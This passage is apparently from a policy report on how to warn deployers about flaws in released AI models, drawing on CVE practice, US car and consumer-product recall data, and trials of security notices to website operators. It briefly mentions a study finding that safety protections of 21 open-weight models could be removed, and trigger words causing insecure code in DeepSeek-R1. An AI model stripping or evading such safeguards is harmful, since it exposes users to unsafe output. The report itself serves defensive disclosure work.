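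Somebody also has to say whether each derivative has inherited the flaw. The CVE programme has been working on this for ordinary software. In January 2026 its board discussed a pilot in which companies that build on other people's software can add a statement to a CVE record about whether the flaw affects their product (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from the planning stage show that the record format had no fields for passing this information down the supply chain. For models, the hobbyist who compressed a model or the company that fine-tuned it could add a similar statement. "Affected", "not affected" and "not yet tested" would be enough options to begin with. Most hobbyists would probably choose "not yet tested", but users would then know to test the model themselves.

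Controlling access is harder, because if anyone can subscribe to notices about "Llama 3.3", attackers can too. The centre therefore could not send out raw reports of unfixed flaws. It would need a restricted list for hosting companies and other deployers it had checked, and an open list that received a notice on the publication date. Restricted lists favour large companies, which have security staff to apply for a place. The centre would also have to turn reports into notices that deployers can use, and send few enough that deployers keep reading them.

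Most deployers would never sign up for a service they had not heard of. Hugging Face could instead subscribe uploaders automatically to the tags of any parent model they declare, and let them opt out. It could receive the reports through its involvement in FLARE-AI. Automatic subscription would still miss companies that download a model and upload nothing, so the site would also need a subscription checkbox at download.

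### Flaws that many models share

Some flaws affect models from several developers. Models may share training data, an ancestor or a training method, and an attack that works on one often works on others. In 2026 a team led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI found that people could modify all 21 leading open-weight models it tested to get around their safety protections, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

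When models from several developers share a flaw, each developer has a reason to let another disclose it first. The first company to warn its users may look as if its model is worse than its competitors', although the company may only be more honest. A researcher who reports the flaw to one developer cannot count on it to tell the others, and a deployer warned by one developer may switch to another model with the same flaw.

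A flaw also gets harder to keep secret as more organisations learn about it. If each organisation independently has a 5% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak among 20 organisations is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A long waiting period is therefore hard to maintain for a flaw that affects the whole industry.

Hosted and open-weight models also need different amounts of time before a flaw is published. If a new jailbreak works on both, the companies with hosted models may block it on their servers within weeks and then see no reason for further delay. If the researcher publishes at that point, deployers of the open-weight models learn about the attack at the same time as attackers. An agreed publication date should leave enough time to give these deployers at least a tested filter before the details come out.

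A coordinator such as CERT is the natural choice to send this warning. It already handles software vulnerabilities that affect many companies, and it has no model to protect. It could publish one notice listing the models that are affected, those that passed the test and those that nobody has tested. That would be more useful than 20 separate notices, because deployers could see which models were safe alternatives. If all the tested models failed, as in the Waterloo study, the coordinator should state that plainly so that deployers don't switch models for no benefit.

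The coordinator would also need authority to act when a developer does not answer or no longer maintains the model. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a precedent, a pilot for AI companies that find bugs in other people's software. If the software's maker does not assign its own CVE identifiers, the AI company may assign one and publish the record after 72 hours, provided nobody else has done so. Three days would be too short for a statistical flaw that takes hundreds of answers to confirm, but a fixed limit would prevent an unresponsive developer from holding up the warning. The pilot covers only software bugs, so an AI company could not use it to get an identifier for dangerous behavior in its own model.

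## Car and consumer product recalls in the United States

An American car maker that finds a safety defect has to write to the owners, pay for the repair and report how many vehicles it has fixed. Nobody keeps such a count for AI models, so recall figures are a useful guide to how many people act on a warning. Car recalls show what a warning can achieve when the sender can find most of the recipients and offers a free remedy. Toys, heaters and strollers are closer to open-weight models, because the maker often doesn't know who bought them.

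### How a car recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees car recalls. A recall begins when NHTSA or the maker decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. The maker then has four duties, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025):

1. It files a defect report that identifies the vehicles, describes the danger and sets out a plan for a free remedy.
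2. It writes to the owners by first-class mail within 60 days of that report. If the remedy isn't ready, this letter is an interim warning, and the maker sends a second one later.
3. It provides the remedy, usually through a dealership.
4. It reports its progress to NHTSA for eight quarters in a row, and then once a year for three years.

Federal law does not require private owners to have recalled cars repaired, though it bans the sale of new recalled cars and the rental of any recalled car until they are repaired, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

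NHTSA measures the result with a completion rate:

completion rate = vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

Cars that a dealer inspects and finds need no repair count as remedied, and cars that have been exported or scrapped are left out of the total. Suppose a recall covers 1,000 cars. Dealers repair 600 and find that another 50 need no repair, while 80 have been exported or scrapped. The completion rate is 650/920, or 71%.

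The deduction is sensible because a scrapped car can no longer hurt anyone, but it lets the rate rise without any repairs. If another 100 unrepaired cars are scrapped, the rate becomes 650/820, or 79%. Makers also tell NHTSA how many owners they could not reach. If those owners' cars are counted as "otherwise unavailable", the rate leaves out the people whom the warning missed. NHTSA cannot check the makers' figures independently.

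### How many cars get repaired

NHTSA analysed 3,297 recalls of cars, vans, SUVs and light trucks from 2010 to 2022. It took each recall's completion rate from the fifth quarterly report, about 15 months after the remedy became available. By then, the major makers had fixed only 62.1% of the vehicles they recalled between 2018 and 2022, although the law required them to send owners a letter and provide a free remedy.

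Large recalls count for more in this average. Fiat Chrysler fixed all of about 700 vehicles in one recall and 86% of about 3,000 in another. Its combined rate was 89%, whereas a simple average of the two would be 93%. A single big recall can so largely determine a maker's result for a year. Mercedes-Benz had a rate of 24.5% for its 2019 recalls and 90.3% for its 2020 recalls. The company probably did not become that much more diligent in a year, and NHTSA warns against using the figures to rank makers.

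Completion rates depend heavily on the age of the car. For recalls in which no vehicle was more than three years old, the rate was 84.1%. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty repairs, and the dealer still has the first buyer's address. Older cars change hands, and their owners often use other garages.

NHTSA writes that rates decline as vehicles age, but its table gives 34.2% for recalls whose oldest vehicle was four to nine years old and 62.6% for ten years and over. The two rows are almost certainly swapped, because the printed rate for ages four to nine is lower than the rate for every model year of that age in NHTSA's appendix, and an average cannot be lower than all the numbers that go into it.

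| Year of recall | Printed rate, ages 4–9 | Lowest rate for any model year aged 4–9 | Printed rate, ages 10 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40.4% | 55.8% | 65.7% |
| 2019 | 45.7% | 53.2% | 66.0% |
| 2020 | 26.6% | 51.2% | 54.4% |
| 2021 | 26.8% | 36.7% | 60.9% |
| 2022 | 31.4% | 37.6% | 66.2% |

With the rows swapped, the rates fall with age, from 84% to 63% to 34%. They are still rough, because NHTSA classifies each recall by its oldest vehicle and more than half of the recalls cover several model years.

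A similar decline seems likely for AI models, as the engineers who downloaded them change jobs and companies forget which products contain them.

### When the remedy is late

Recall completion rates were about 80% when a remedy was available within 60 days of the defect report, but about 50% when owners had to wait a year. NHTSA starts counting the quarters when the remedy becomes available, so lack of time doesn't explain the difference. The difference suggests that some owners become frustrated or lose interest when they ask for a repair and can't get one.

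Some of the gap probably has other causes, because the recalls with long delays include some very large ones for old cars. NHTSA tested 13 possible predictors of the completion rate. The best three were the age of the oldest vehicle, the maker and the delay, so delay seems to explain something that age alone does not. A statistical model built on these three came within 10 percentage points of the true rate for only 61% of the recalls.

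Words such as "death" and "fire" in the description of the risk were not among the three best predictors. This is only weak evidence that owners ignore the severity of a defect, because such words are a poor measure of severity. NHTSA points out that even a recall for a wrong tire-pressure label may mention a "crash".

Delays are still common. In September 2026, Ford owners were waiting months for recall repairs, largely because suppliers need time to produce enough replacement parts, according to *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026).

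A developer with corrected weights has no such shortage, since it can copy them for everyone at once. The delay comes earlier, while the developer retrains the model or tries to find out whether retraining works. If it tells deployers about a flaw in January and has no fix until the following January, many of them may have stopped paying attention by then.

The two letters used in a car recall would suit a flaw in a released AI model. The first could offer an interim remedy, such as a filter, and the second could provide the corrected weights. Car owners seldom have an interim remedy other than not driving the car.

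### Takata

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that could explode. They have killed 27 people in the United States and injured more than 400, and the recall grew to 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers, according to GAO. Of all car recalls, this one is the most like a flaw in a widely used base AI model, because one company's component was inside many other companies' products and most owners knew only the carmaker's name.

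The recall of Takata airbags went badly at first. Some of the cars were up to 20 years old, and there were not enough replacement parts. Mercedes-Benz had a completion rate of 12.2% for its Takata recalls and 70.2% for its others. Nearly every major carmaker with a Takata recall had a lower completion rate for it than for its other recalls, though Honda's gap was much smaller.

NHTSA then coordinated the supply of parts among the makers so that they went first to the cars at greatest risk, mainly older cars and those that had spent years in hot, humid places. NHTSA also required makers to do much more to reach owners. Makers contacted owners at least once a month, by certified mail, postcard, email, phone and social media, in English and Spanish, with pictures that made the danger clear. They offered loan cars and towing, and sent mechanics to repair some cars where they were parked. Insurers,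 independent garages and state motor-vehicle departments helped notify owners. By January 2024 the completion rate was almost 80%.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from better warnings. Replacement parts became easier to get during the same years, and the formula stopped counting unrepaired cars once they were scrapped. Still, an owner who has ignored the first letter for years probably won't act without further prompting, and GAO considers the work with outside organisations a key reason for the improvement. GAO recommended that NHTSA regularly research why owners do or don't respond to recalls. It still listed that recommendation as open in January 2026, when NHTSA said the first steps were almost complete.

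Monthly reminders through five channels are reasonable for a part that can kill the driver. For a flaw like R1's insecure code, they would mostly annoy people it doesn't affect. The mobile mechanics are a better example for AI developers to copy, because they removed most of the work of complying. A developer could similarly send deployers a finished filter and a short test program with the warning, instead of advising them to "implement appropriate safeguards".

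### Companies that can insist on a repair

Even people who drive for a living often leave recalls unrepaired. The vehicle-history company Carfax examined more than 437,000 taxis and rideshare vehicles in 16 large American cities and found that nearly 27% had at least one unfixed recall (Overby, 2026, *More than quarter of taxi or rideshare vehicles in 16 markets*). This doesn't mean that 73% of recall repairs were completed, because one car can have several recalls, and some may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on. Although the repairs are free, a driver can lose a day's fares while the car is in the garage.

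Rideshare companies can press drivers to get recalled cars repaired because they decide which cars may take passengers. Some told GAO that they suspend a car with an open "Do Not Drive" recall, the most urgent kind, until the owner has it repaired. For other recalls, they send drivers occasional notices, and their terms of service make drivers responsible for repairs. Officials and industry representatives knew of only one state, Maryland, with a rule specifically about recalls on rideshare vehicles.

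Cloud and hosting companies could treat flawed models the same way. They could refuse to run a model version with an extremely dangerous flaw and notify customers of lesser ones. The bar for refusing should be high, since shutting down a hospital's note-taking tool overnight can also harm patients.

### Consumer products: 6% and 50%

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of thousands of kinds of consumer goods, from toys to off-road vehicles. If a firm can contact all or nearly all buyers by mail, email or phone, it does so, and CPSC publishes a "recall alert" with limited distribution. Otherwise, the firm issues a joint press release with CPSC and relies on the news media to reach people.

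Carol Cave of CPSC's compliance office said at a workshop in July 2017 that consumers had about 50% of products repaired, replaced or refunded after recall alerts, but only 6% after press releases (CPSC, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts 2018*, 2018). The average for all products in consumers' hands was also about 6%, which suggests that recall alerts covered only a small share of them.

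The two groups of recalls differ in more than how people were notified, and most of the other differences make direct notice look more effective than it is. The comparison therefore doesn't show that writing to people directly makes them eight times as likely to act.

Price is the most obvious difference. Firms are more likely to know who bought an expensive product, and people take more trouble over one. The completion rate was about 4% for products under $20 and about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more. Walt Sanders, a former CPSC employee, told the workshop about a 2004 recall of bicycle frames that cost $8,000 each. The company had the names of all 425 buyers and wrote to them, and in return CPSC agreed not to issue a press release. Because the frames were so expensive, owners of cracked ones would probably have responded to almost any kind of notice.

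The danger also differed. Two of the recalls, each covering roughly 200,000 units, were of personal emergency transmitters, which people use to call for help. The defect meant the device might fail in an emergency, and the firms had their customers' contact details. Both recalls had very high completion rates. If CPSC counted them as recall alerts, they may account for much of the 50%.

The press-release group doesn't isolate the effect of public announcements either, because it can include recalls in which the firm also wrote to some buyers. A firm with contact details for a third of its buyers can write to them, but CPSC's rule would still put the recall in the press-release group because the firm cannot reach nearly all of them.

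Price can't explain the whole gap, though. None of the price groups Cave described had a completion rate above about a third, even after she removed one huge recall that had lowered the average for products costing $1,000 to $4,999. A group with a rate of 50% must therefore have had some other advantage, and direct contact with customers is a likely one. A home-shopping retailer that had its customers' contact details told CPSC in 2003 that 60% of them responded to its recalls.

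### What happened when more parents registered

Child car seats are a better test because a rule increased the number of buyers that makers could reach. From 1993, American makers had to supply a postage-paid registration form with each new seat. The share of seats that buyers registered rose from 3% to an average of 27% in 1996 to 2000, and the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%, according to CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012).

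Registration rose by 24 percentage points and repairs by 7.7. If the forms caused the whole increase, there was roughly one extra repair for every three extra registrations. That effect is smaller than the 44-point gap between press releases and recall alerts, but still large. However, the recalls themselves or news coverage of child safety may also have changed during those years. Only a randomised test can rule this out, and researchers have run such tests with website operators.

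A ninefold increase in car seat registration did not produce nine times as many repairs, because some parents had already heard about recalls from the news or in shops. Some of the additional mailed notices therefore went to people who would have acted anyway. An AI developer that adds a registration form should expect the same overlap if the news already covers its flaws.

Public announcements can reach many people when direct contact is rare. Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission studied 32 recalls of cribs and strollers from 2010 and 2011, which covered more than 13 million products with an average price of $188. The firms reported sending only about 467,000 direct notices, but consumers made about 1.2 million inquiries. More than 450,000 of these went to 15 firms that had reported no direct notices. Among consumers who told the firm how they first heard of the recall, 44% named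 a website, 9% a letter and 8% a phone call.

These figures are rough because only 13 firms recorded how people had heard about the recall, and some consumers remembered phone calls that the firm said it had never made. An inquiry also doesn't mean that the product was repaired. On average, the firms corrected 15% of the products they had sold, which is above the 6% for consumer goods in general but below the lowest yearly rate for cars, 52% in 2015.

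Stroller buyers' addresses also go out of date quickly, since 18% of American children aged one to four moved house within a year in 2010–11. About a quarter of strollers and more than a third of cribs also pass to a second family, which the maker has no record of. These second-hand owners are in much the same position as people who run a mirror copy of a model.

### What a completion rate counts

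CPSC also reports a much higher overall completion rate of 65% across 865 closed cases (Williams, 2018, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*). But this rate includes products that were still with manufacturers, distributors and shops.

A hypothetical recall of 1,000 heaters shows how both figures can be true. Suppose 700 heaters are still in warehouses and shops, and the firm corrects 90% of them, or 630. The other 300 are in people's homes, and customers return 6% of them, or 18. The overall correction rate is 648 out of 1,000, or about 65%, but 282 heaters that could start a fire remain in people's homes.

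An AI developer could make its results look good in the same way, by counting copies on its own servers and official pages as corrected. Anyone who publishes a completion rate for a model should give separate figures for copies the developer controls and copies it doesn't.

The consumer figure also has problems. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) criticised CPSC for judging recalls only by how many products were repaired, replaced or refunded. Someone who hears that a toy from a fast-food meal is dangerous will probably throw it away, which removes the danger but counts as a failure. At the workshop, the lawyer Chuck Samuels similarly wanted CPSC to count only products still in use, and to allow for people who had repaired the product themselves or used it differently.

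CPSC's staff had made part of this adjustment for the cribs and strollers. They estimated that only 6.3 million of the 13 million were still in use, which raised the average completion rate from 15% to 20%, but most of the products still in use remained uncorrected.

Other errors make recalls look more successful than they are. When the remedy is a repair kit, CPSC knows how many people asked for one but not how many installed it. Nancy Cowles of the advocacy group Kids In Danger pointed out that the 865 cases were all closed recalls, and that CPSC tends to keep a recall open when the response is poor. GAO also found that a quarter of firms had submitted less than half of their required monthly progress reports.

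GAO suggested adding measures such as the number of people who received a direct notice or responded to a social media post. These would help show where a recall is failing, but a person who watches a video about a dangerous crib may still keep using it.

A deployer that reads the warning and switches to a competitor's AI model is like a consumer who throws away a recalled toy. If the developer counts only downloads of its corrected version, it cannot tell that deployer from one that ignored the warning. A short reply form with options such as "updated", "added a filter" and "stopped using the model" would catch some of these cases, though many deployers would not fill it in.

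### Names, remedies and firms that refuse

CPSC's communications staff have learned to name the product people own rather than the defective part. In their example of a furnace with a faulty component, homeowners can't tell whether they have the component, but they can read the brand and model on the furnace. CPSC therefore prefers to recall the furnace and explain the component further down in the notice. Similarly, a clinic that uses an AI tool to write letters may not know which base model the tool uses, so a warning to the clinic should name the tool, not the base model.

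Cave also reported that consumers respond better when a firm lets them choose among several remedies, though the data cannot show that the choice was the cause. But a developer could easily offer deployers both a corrected model and a filter for the old one. A small company may take the new model at once, while a hospital that has spent months testing the old one may prefer the filter.

More dangerous products had lower completion rates than those in the CPSC's Fast Track programme, which is for expedited recalls. Firms that volunteer for a quick recall may be better organised, and their products may have spent less time on the market, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that consumers are indifferent to danger.

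When a firm refuses to hold a recall, CPSC can publish a warning on its own. CPSC announced a record 422 recalls in 2025, 28% more than the year before, according to the product safety consultant Don Mays. He calculates that the total would have been 541 if every firm named in CPSC's warnings had agreed to a recall. The 119 cases without a recall are a precedent for a flaw in an AI model whose developer doesn't respond. A public body can still tell people to stop using the product, but without the maker's cooperation it has no list of buyers and nobody to pay for a remedy.

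With more than eight recalls a week, few people can follow them all. Consumer Federation of America (2018) and five other advocacy groups suspected that most owners of a recalled product never hear about it. They argued that busy parents won't follow a stroller manufacturer on social media in case of a recall, and proposed letting people sign up at the checkout for recall alerts by text message. CPSC was also interested in "targeted notice", which is aimed at likely owners whose names are unknown, for example through search advertisements. Pollitzer and DiMatteo (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness*, drafted a request asking firms how well this worked. For an AI model, the equivalent might be a warning that appears when a programmer searches for the model's name or installs software made to run it.

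### What an open-weight model lacks

A car recall relies on a register of owners, a free replacement, a network of dealers and a count of the affected cars, all of which exist only in incomplete form, at best, for an open-weight model.

American states record who owns each car, and they update the record when someone sells it. An AI developer has at most a list of the people who requested access to a gated model. For an ungated model, the press-release recalls are the closer comparison, though the 6% figure doesn't predict how users of an AI model would respond. A company with a product to protect has more reason to act than someone with a $15 toaster, but it may find it harder to learn that it is affected. The car seat recalls suggest that even partial registration is worth having.

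Corrected weights cost nothing to copy, whereas each replacement airbag costs money to make. But a deployer has to test the new model, repeat any fine-tuning and perhaps rewrite its prompts, all at its own expense, while a car owner only has to bring the car in and gets it back working as before. GAO reports that car makers now fix a growing number of defects by sending software updates directly to the cars. They can do this because they keep a connection to the car after selling it. A developer has a similar connection only where a deployer's program still fetches the latest version from the developer's page.

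If an owner ignores a recall letter, a dealer can still notice the open recall when the car comes in for an oil change. Nobody regularly services a deployed model, but hosting companies and the makers of popular derivatives could do part of the dealers' work, since they have customers and the skills to make the repair. However, a hobbyist who compressed a model for laptops has no contract with the developer and will probably not be paid to compress the repaired version.

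NHTSA can compare the number of vehicles a maker has repaired with the number it recalled, and ask the maker to write to owners again if too few have been repaired. The developer of a released AI model has no count of the people who need a correction, which makes all the other problems with warning them harder to see. If 5,000 people download a corrected model, the developer cannot tell whether that is nearly everyone who needed it or one in a hundred.

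The developer could still calculate a true completion rate for the deployments it can count, such as those of the hosting companies and the 100 most-downloaded derivatives. It could contact all of them and publish the share that had dealt with the flaw after 15 months, the interval NHTSA uses. These deployers would be the easiest to reach, so the rate would be weak evidence about private copies. But a low rate even among these deployers would be a clear sign that the warning had failed.

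## Warnings to website and server operators: what experiments found

Security researchers can leave some website operators unwarned for a few weeks and compare them with those they warned. The comparison shows how many operators would have acted without a warning, whereas recall figures do not show how many owners would have acted without a letter. These trials are the closest controlled evidence on warning AI deployers. The operators are scattered, many know little about security, and the sender has usually never dealt with them before.

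Most of the trials follow the same steps:

1. The researchers scan the internet for sites with a flaw that is visible from outside.
2. They divide the sites into groups at random. Some groups receive a notice, often in different versions, and a control group receives none.
3. They scan the same sites again over the following weeks and count how many still have the flaw.
4. At the end, they usually warn the control group too.

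A control group is essential because many operators fix flaws without being warned. In a 2016 trial, 25.8% of the WordPress sites whose operators the researchers tried to warn no longer had the flaw after about a month, compared with 23.3% of the sites in the control group.

### A trial with 581 hacked websites

Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed recent trial in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*. Attackers had altered German websites so that some search results for them led to fake pharmacies or casinos. People who went to a site directly saw nothing unusual, so its owner could overlook the attack for months. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is similarly hard to notice in normal use.

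The team looked up each site's contact address by hand and sent notices to 581 owners between April 2022 and November 2023. The notices came from a university, the site's own hosting company or the German government's computer emergency team. One version only described the problem, a second warned that the hosting company might block the site, and a third warned that the site's reputation would suffer. Owners who had not responded or fixed the problem after two weeks got one reminder. Another 205 sites received no notice.

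After eight weeks, 42% of the notified sites were clean. Of the 133 unnotified sites that the team could follow day by day, apparently only 16, or 12%, got rid of the redirects. The two percentages come from slightly different sets of sites, but that can't explain such a large gap.

Neither the sender nor the wording made a significant difference. The average time to a fix, counting unfixed sites as 56 days, was 39.8 days for the university, 39.6 for the hosting companies and 41.9 for the emergency team, compared with 51.6 days without a notice. Each average has a margin of error of four or five days, so one sender may be slightly better than another. The groups were not fully random. The hosting companies wrote only to their own customers, and the emergency team never put schools, hospitals, doctors or lawyers in the control group because it thought they needed to be warned.

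Hennig and colleagues then phoned owners who had not fixed their sites. They reached 210, at least 89 of whom had not noticed or could not remember the email. Only two of the 581 emails had bounced, so most of the others had probably arrived and gone unread.

Forty-two owners agreed to a longer interview, and 28 of them had read the notice. Eleven thought it was spam. One found it implausible that a federal office would check an unimportant website for free. Nine did not think the problem was urgent, including a web agency that was too busy with its customers' sites to fix its own. Eleven believed they had already removed the hack. Only two said they wanted to act but did not know how.

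Some owners mistakenly thought they had fixed the problem, which is a reason to send AI deployers a test program as well as written instructions. The German notices explained how to find the redirects with a search engine, but four owners could not reproduce the problem, at least one because they had not read the instructions carefully.

### How much a notice adds

The German result is better than most. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) studied 44,790 websites. Nearly all had known flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites, and 925 had flaws specific to the site. *Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) tested warnings again, on WordPress sites and on sites that had accidentally exposed their source code. *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested notices about faulty encryption settings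 and, separately, about certificates from the company Symantec that browsers were about to reject.

An earlier campaign warned server operators about Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that became public in April 2014. According to Zeng and colleagues, the notices raised the share of patched servers by 13 percentage points in eight days, a relative increase of 47%. These figures imply that about 28% of servers were patched without a notice and about 41% with one.

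| Trial | Flaw | Fixed after a notice | Fixed without one | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed campaign, 2014 | Bug in encryption software | about 41% | about 28% | 8 days |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Known flaws in WordPress | 25.8% | 23.3% | 5 weeks |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Flaws specific to one site | 12.6% | 2.2% | 5 weeks |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Known flaws in WordPress | 16.5% | 14.2% | 6 weeks |
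| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Exposed source code | 24.1% | 13.0% | 6 weeks |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2019 | Symantec certificates | about 88% | about 88% | about 6 weeks |
| Hennig and colleagues, 2025 | Hidden redirects | 42.0% | about 12% | 8 weeks |

Notices made little difference for WordPress, where updates were already available and many sites install them automatically. They made more difference for site-specific flaws, which the owners almost certainly had not heard about elsewhere. A notice about R1's trigger words would be more like the notices about site-specific flaws, while one saying that Gemma sometimes invents facts would be more like the WordPress notices.

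Operators also seem to respond more to warnings about an actual attack on their site than to warnings about a possible one. Zeng and colleagues report that in earlier trials with infected websites, notices raised the share of sites cleaned by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the gain for most other weaknesses was below 10. The trials differed in other ways too, but a developer that knows a flaw has caused real harm should probably state this at the top of the warning.

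In the 2016 trial, warnings clearly failed most often because they didn't reach people. Recipients opened only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports, or 5.8%. About 40% of the sites whose reports were opened were later fixed. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.3%, close to the 2.5-point improvement that notices produced for WordPress. The match is partly luck, since some of those readers would have updated anyway.

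Operators may read a warning and still not fix the problem. In 2018, about three-quarters of the operators who opened a report about exposed source code fixed the problem, compared with little more than a third of those who opened one about WordPress, who only had to install an update. Stock and colleagues asked 360 of the operators who had not installed it why they hadn't. Only 15 replied, and six of them saw no need to update, in some cases because they planned to stop using WordPress.

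Sites that stayed vulnerable after someone had opened the report had gone an average of 115 days without new content, compared with 60 days for sites that became safe. A chatbot that nobody has worked on for a year may also be hard to get fixed, even if its owner reads the warning.

### Spam filters, letters and phone calls

Many notices never reach an inbox. In the 2016 trial, Stock and colleagues wrote to standard addresses such as "security@" and "webmaster@" at each site in one group. For half of the WordPress sites in that group, every message bounced. Addresses from WHOIS, the public register of domain owners, worked better but were missing for about a fifth of the sites.

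Spam filters stop more of the warning emails. Two years later, some of the emails contained an image that showed when a recipient opened the message. The image was loaded by 10% of sites whose mail went to Google, compared with 45% for Microsoft and 37% for other providers. Google's filter had probably diverted many of the messages. A developer that plans to email thousands of deployers should therefore contact the large mail companies first, since a single company's filter can keep many of the warnings from being read.

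For sites that had shown no response to its emails, the 2018 team also tried letters, phone calls, contact forms, social media, and email addresses it had found by hand.

| Channel | Sites contacted | Sites that opened the report |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 46 | 8 |
| Letter | 67 | 10 |
| Social media | 91 | 12 |
| Contact form | 69 | 8 |
| Email to an address found by hand | 91 | 0 |

The work took about 60 hours and led to 19 fixes, or roughly three hours per fix. These were difficult cases, and some of the owners might have fixed the problem anyway. Nobody could phone everyone who runs a popular AI model if each fix took three hours. But a hosting company or the maker of a derivative with 100,000 users is well worth three hours, so a developer should phone them first.

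Letters did much better in a large German trial by Maass and colleagues in 2021. They warned website owners who used Google Analytics, a visitor-counting service, without the privacy setting that hides part of each visitor's internet address. Their messages used 12 combinations of sender, wording and channel. The share of sites fixed ranged from 33.9% for the worst combination, which used email, to 76.3% for the best, which used letters.

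The sender and the wording also varied, so the 42-point difference isn't due to using paper letters alone. Some versions cited European data-protection law and the possibility of a fine, and some came from a university's law group. Hennig and colleagues report that the legal wording raised the rate significantly and that letters also did better than email.

A legal warning should be accurate. Hennig and colleagues wanted to include one in their trial, but German law gave only vague grounds for holding the owner of a hacked site liable. They also considered an earlier study by Princeton researchers in which legal language had frightened and angered recipients. If an AI developer tells deployers that the law requires them to act, and this is doubtful, more of them may respond that time, but they will have less reason to trust the developer's next warning.

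### What to put in the message

Small changes of wording have had little effect. Zeng and colleagues found no detectable difference in effect between messages about the danger to a site's visitors and more technical ones, between general and specific subject lines, or between English and the owner's language. In 2018, a friendly first message that left out the details and asked for the right person to contact did no better than a full notice. A digital signature proving who had sent the email did not help either.

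The amount of useful detail in a warning seems to matter more. Li and colleagues wrote to network operators in 2016 about exposed industrial control systems, badly configured firewalls and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. According to Zeng and colleagues, more comprehensive messages led to more repairs.

Stock and colleagues found the opposite when they emailed full details to the WordPress sites left over from their control group, but the test was not fair because operators who fix things quickly had already dropped out of that group. The longer emails also contained more links, which may have triggered spam filters. Many recipients distrust links too. One wrote in the 2018 survey that a link to an outside site made them "immediately think it may be a phishing attempt". A warning about an AI model should therefore put everything the deployer needs in the email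 itself and include a link only for those who want more.

The largest reported improvement came from doing more of the recipients' work for them. Mirian (2023), in *On the Theory and Practice of Vulnerability Remediation*, describes system administrators who received a weekly security report but had to look up the flaws on their machines themselves. Mirian replaced the report with a notice about a single flaw, with clear instructions and an attached list of every affected machine, and the share of machines patched rose from 3% to 78%.

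This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, and the slides omit the organisation's name and the number of machines covered. The administrators were a known group who already received regular reports, so the change could not have had the same effect on strangers. In interviews, some administrators said the emails were so alike that they were easy to ignore, and others said notices arrived outside their normal update schedule.

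Still, the old report was so inconvenient that a large improvement is believable. An AI developer could not attach a list of each deployer's affected products, because it does not know them. But a company's own security team, if it keeps a record of which products use which models, could turn a general warning about R1 into a short list of affected products for each programmer.

Sending one reminder seems worthwhile, but sending more does not. In the 2018 trial, the notified sites with exposed source code were 7 points ahead of the control group after two weeks. The lead grew to 11 points after a first reminder, and a second reminder did not increase it.

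### When a deadline makes the notice unnecessary

In 2017, Google and Mozilla lost confidence in the way Symantec issued certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity to a browser. They announced that from April 2018 their browsers would show a full-screen warning to anyone who visited a site with an affected certificate. In March, Zeng and colleagues found 715 such sites, notified the operators of 665 and kept the other 50 as a control group.

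The notices went out five days after the scan, and by then 30% to 40% of the sites had replaced their certificates. By the end, about 88% of each group had done so. With only 50 control sites, the trial could have missed a difference of several percentage points, but a notice could not have added much when most sites replaced their certificates without one. The owners had probably heard about the problem already, and they knew they would soon lose visitors if they ignored it.

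The results for warnings about expiring certificates were similar. Between 85% and 90% of the sites that received no warning renewed their certificates within two weeks, though many of them probably used software that renews certificates automatically.

Publicity without a deadline had a weaker effect. Heartbleed was in the news for weeks, but no browser blocked the affected servers. About 56% of them had been patched after 24 days, according to Zeng and colleagues. This figure excludes many devices that the researchers did not expect anyone could patch. Stable Diffusion 1.5 likewise stayed popular through months of news coverage.

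Browser makers can set a deadline for websites because nearly every visitor uses a browser. For open-weight models, the closest counterpart to the browser is the software people use to load and run them. If its makers agreed that a model was seriously flawed, a new version could show a warning whenever someone loaded a file whose hash matched that model's. The warning would reach people with private copies without anyone needing to know their names. Deployers who never update the software would not see it, and others could turn it off, but it would be much harder to overlook than an email.

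### Hosting companies and other go-betweens

Hosting companies often do not pass warnings on to their customers, so writing to one company instead of a thousand customers is less efficient than it sounds. In the 2016 trial, Stock and colleagues asked hosting and network companies to pass on the warnings for one group of sites. They reached 592 companies responsible for about 4,000 sites. The five largest were responsible for 2,082 of those sites, and none of the five opened any of the reports. Overall, the sites in this group did no better than sites whose owners were emailed directly.

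One company threatened to sue the university on the second day unless the researchers stopped checking its network. Other companies told customers to fix the flaw quickly or have their sites taken down, and the researchers had to explain that this was a misunderstanding.

National computer emergency teams were only somewhat more helpful. Of the 20 teams the researchers contacted, 18 replied, but 10 of those never opened a report. Li and colleagues had the same experience. A closed community of security professionals called Ops-T did much better, and the German team, which already knew the researchers, also seemed more willing to forward their messages. A developer should therefore get to know the companies that host its models before it has a flaw to report.

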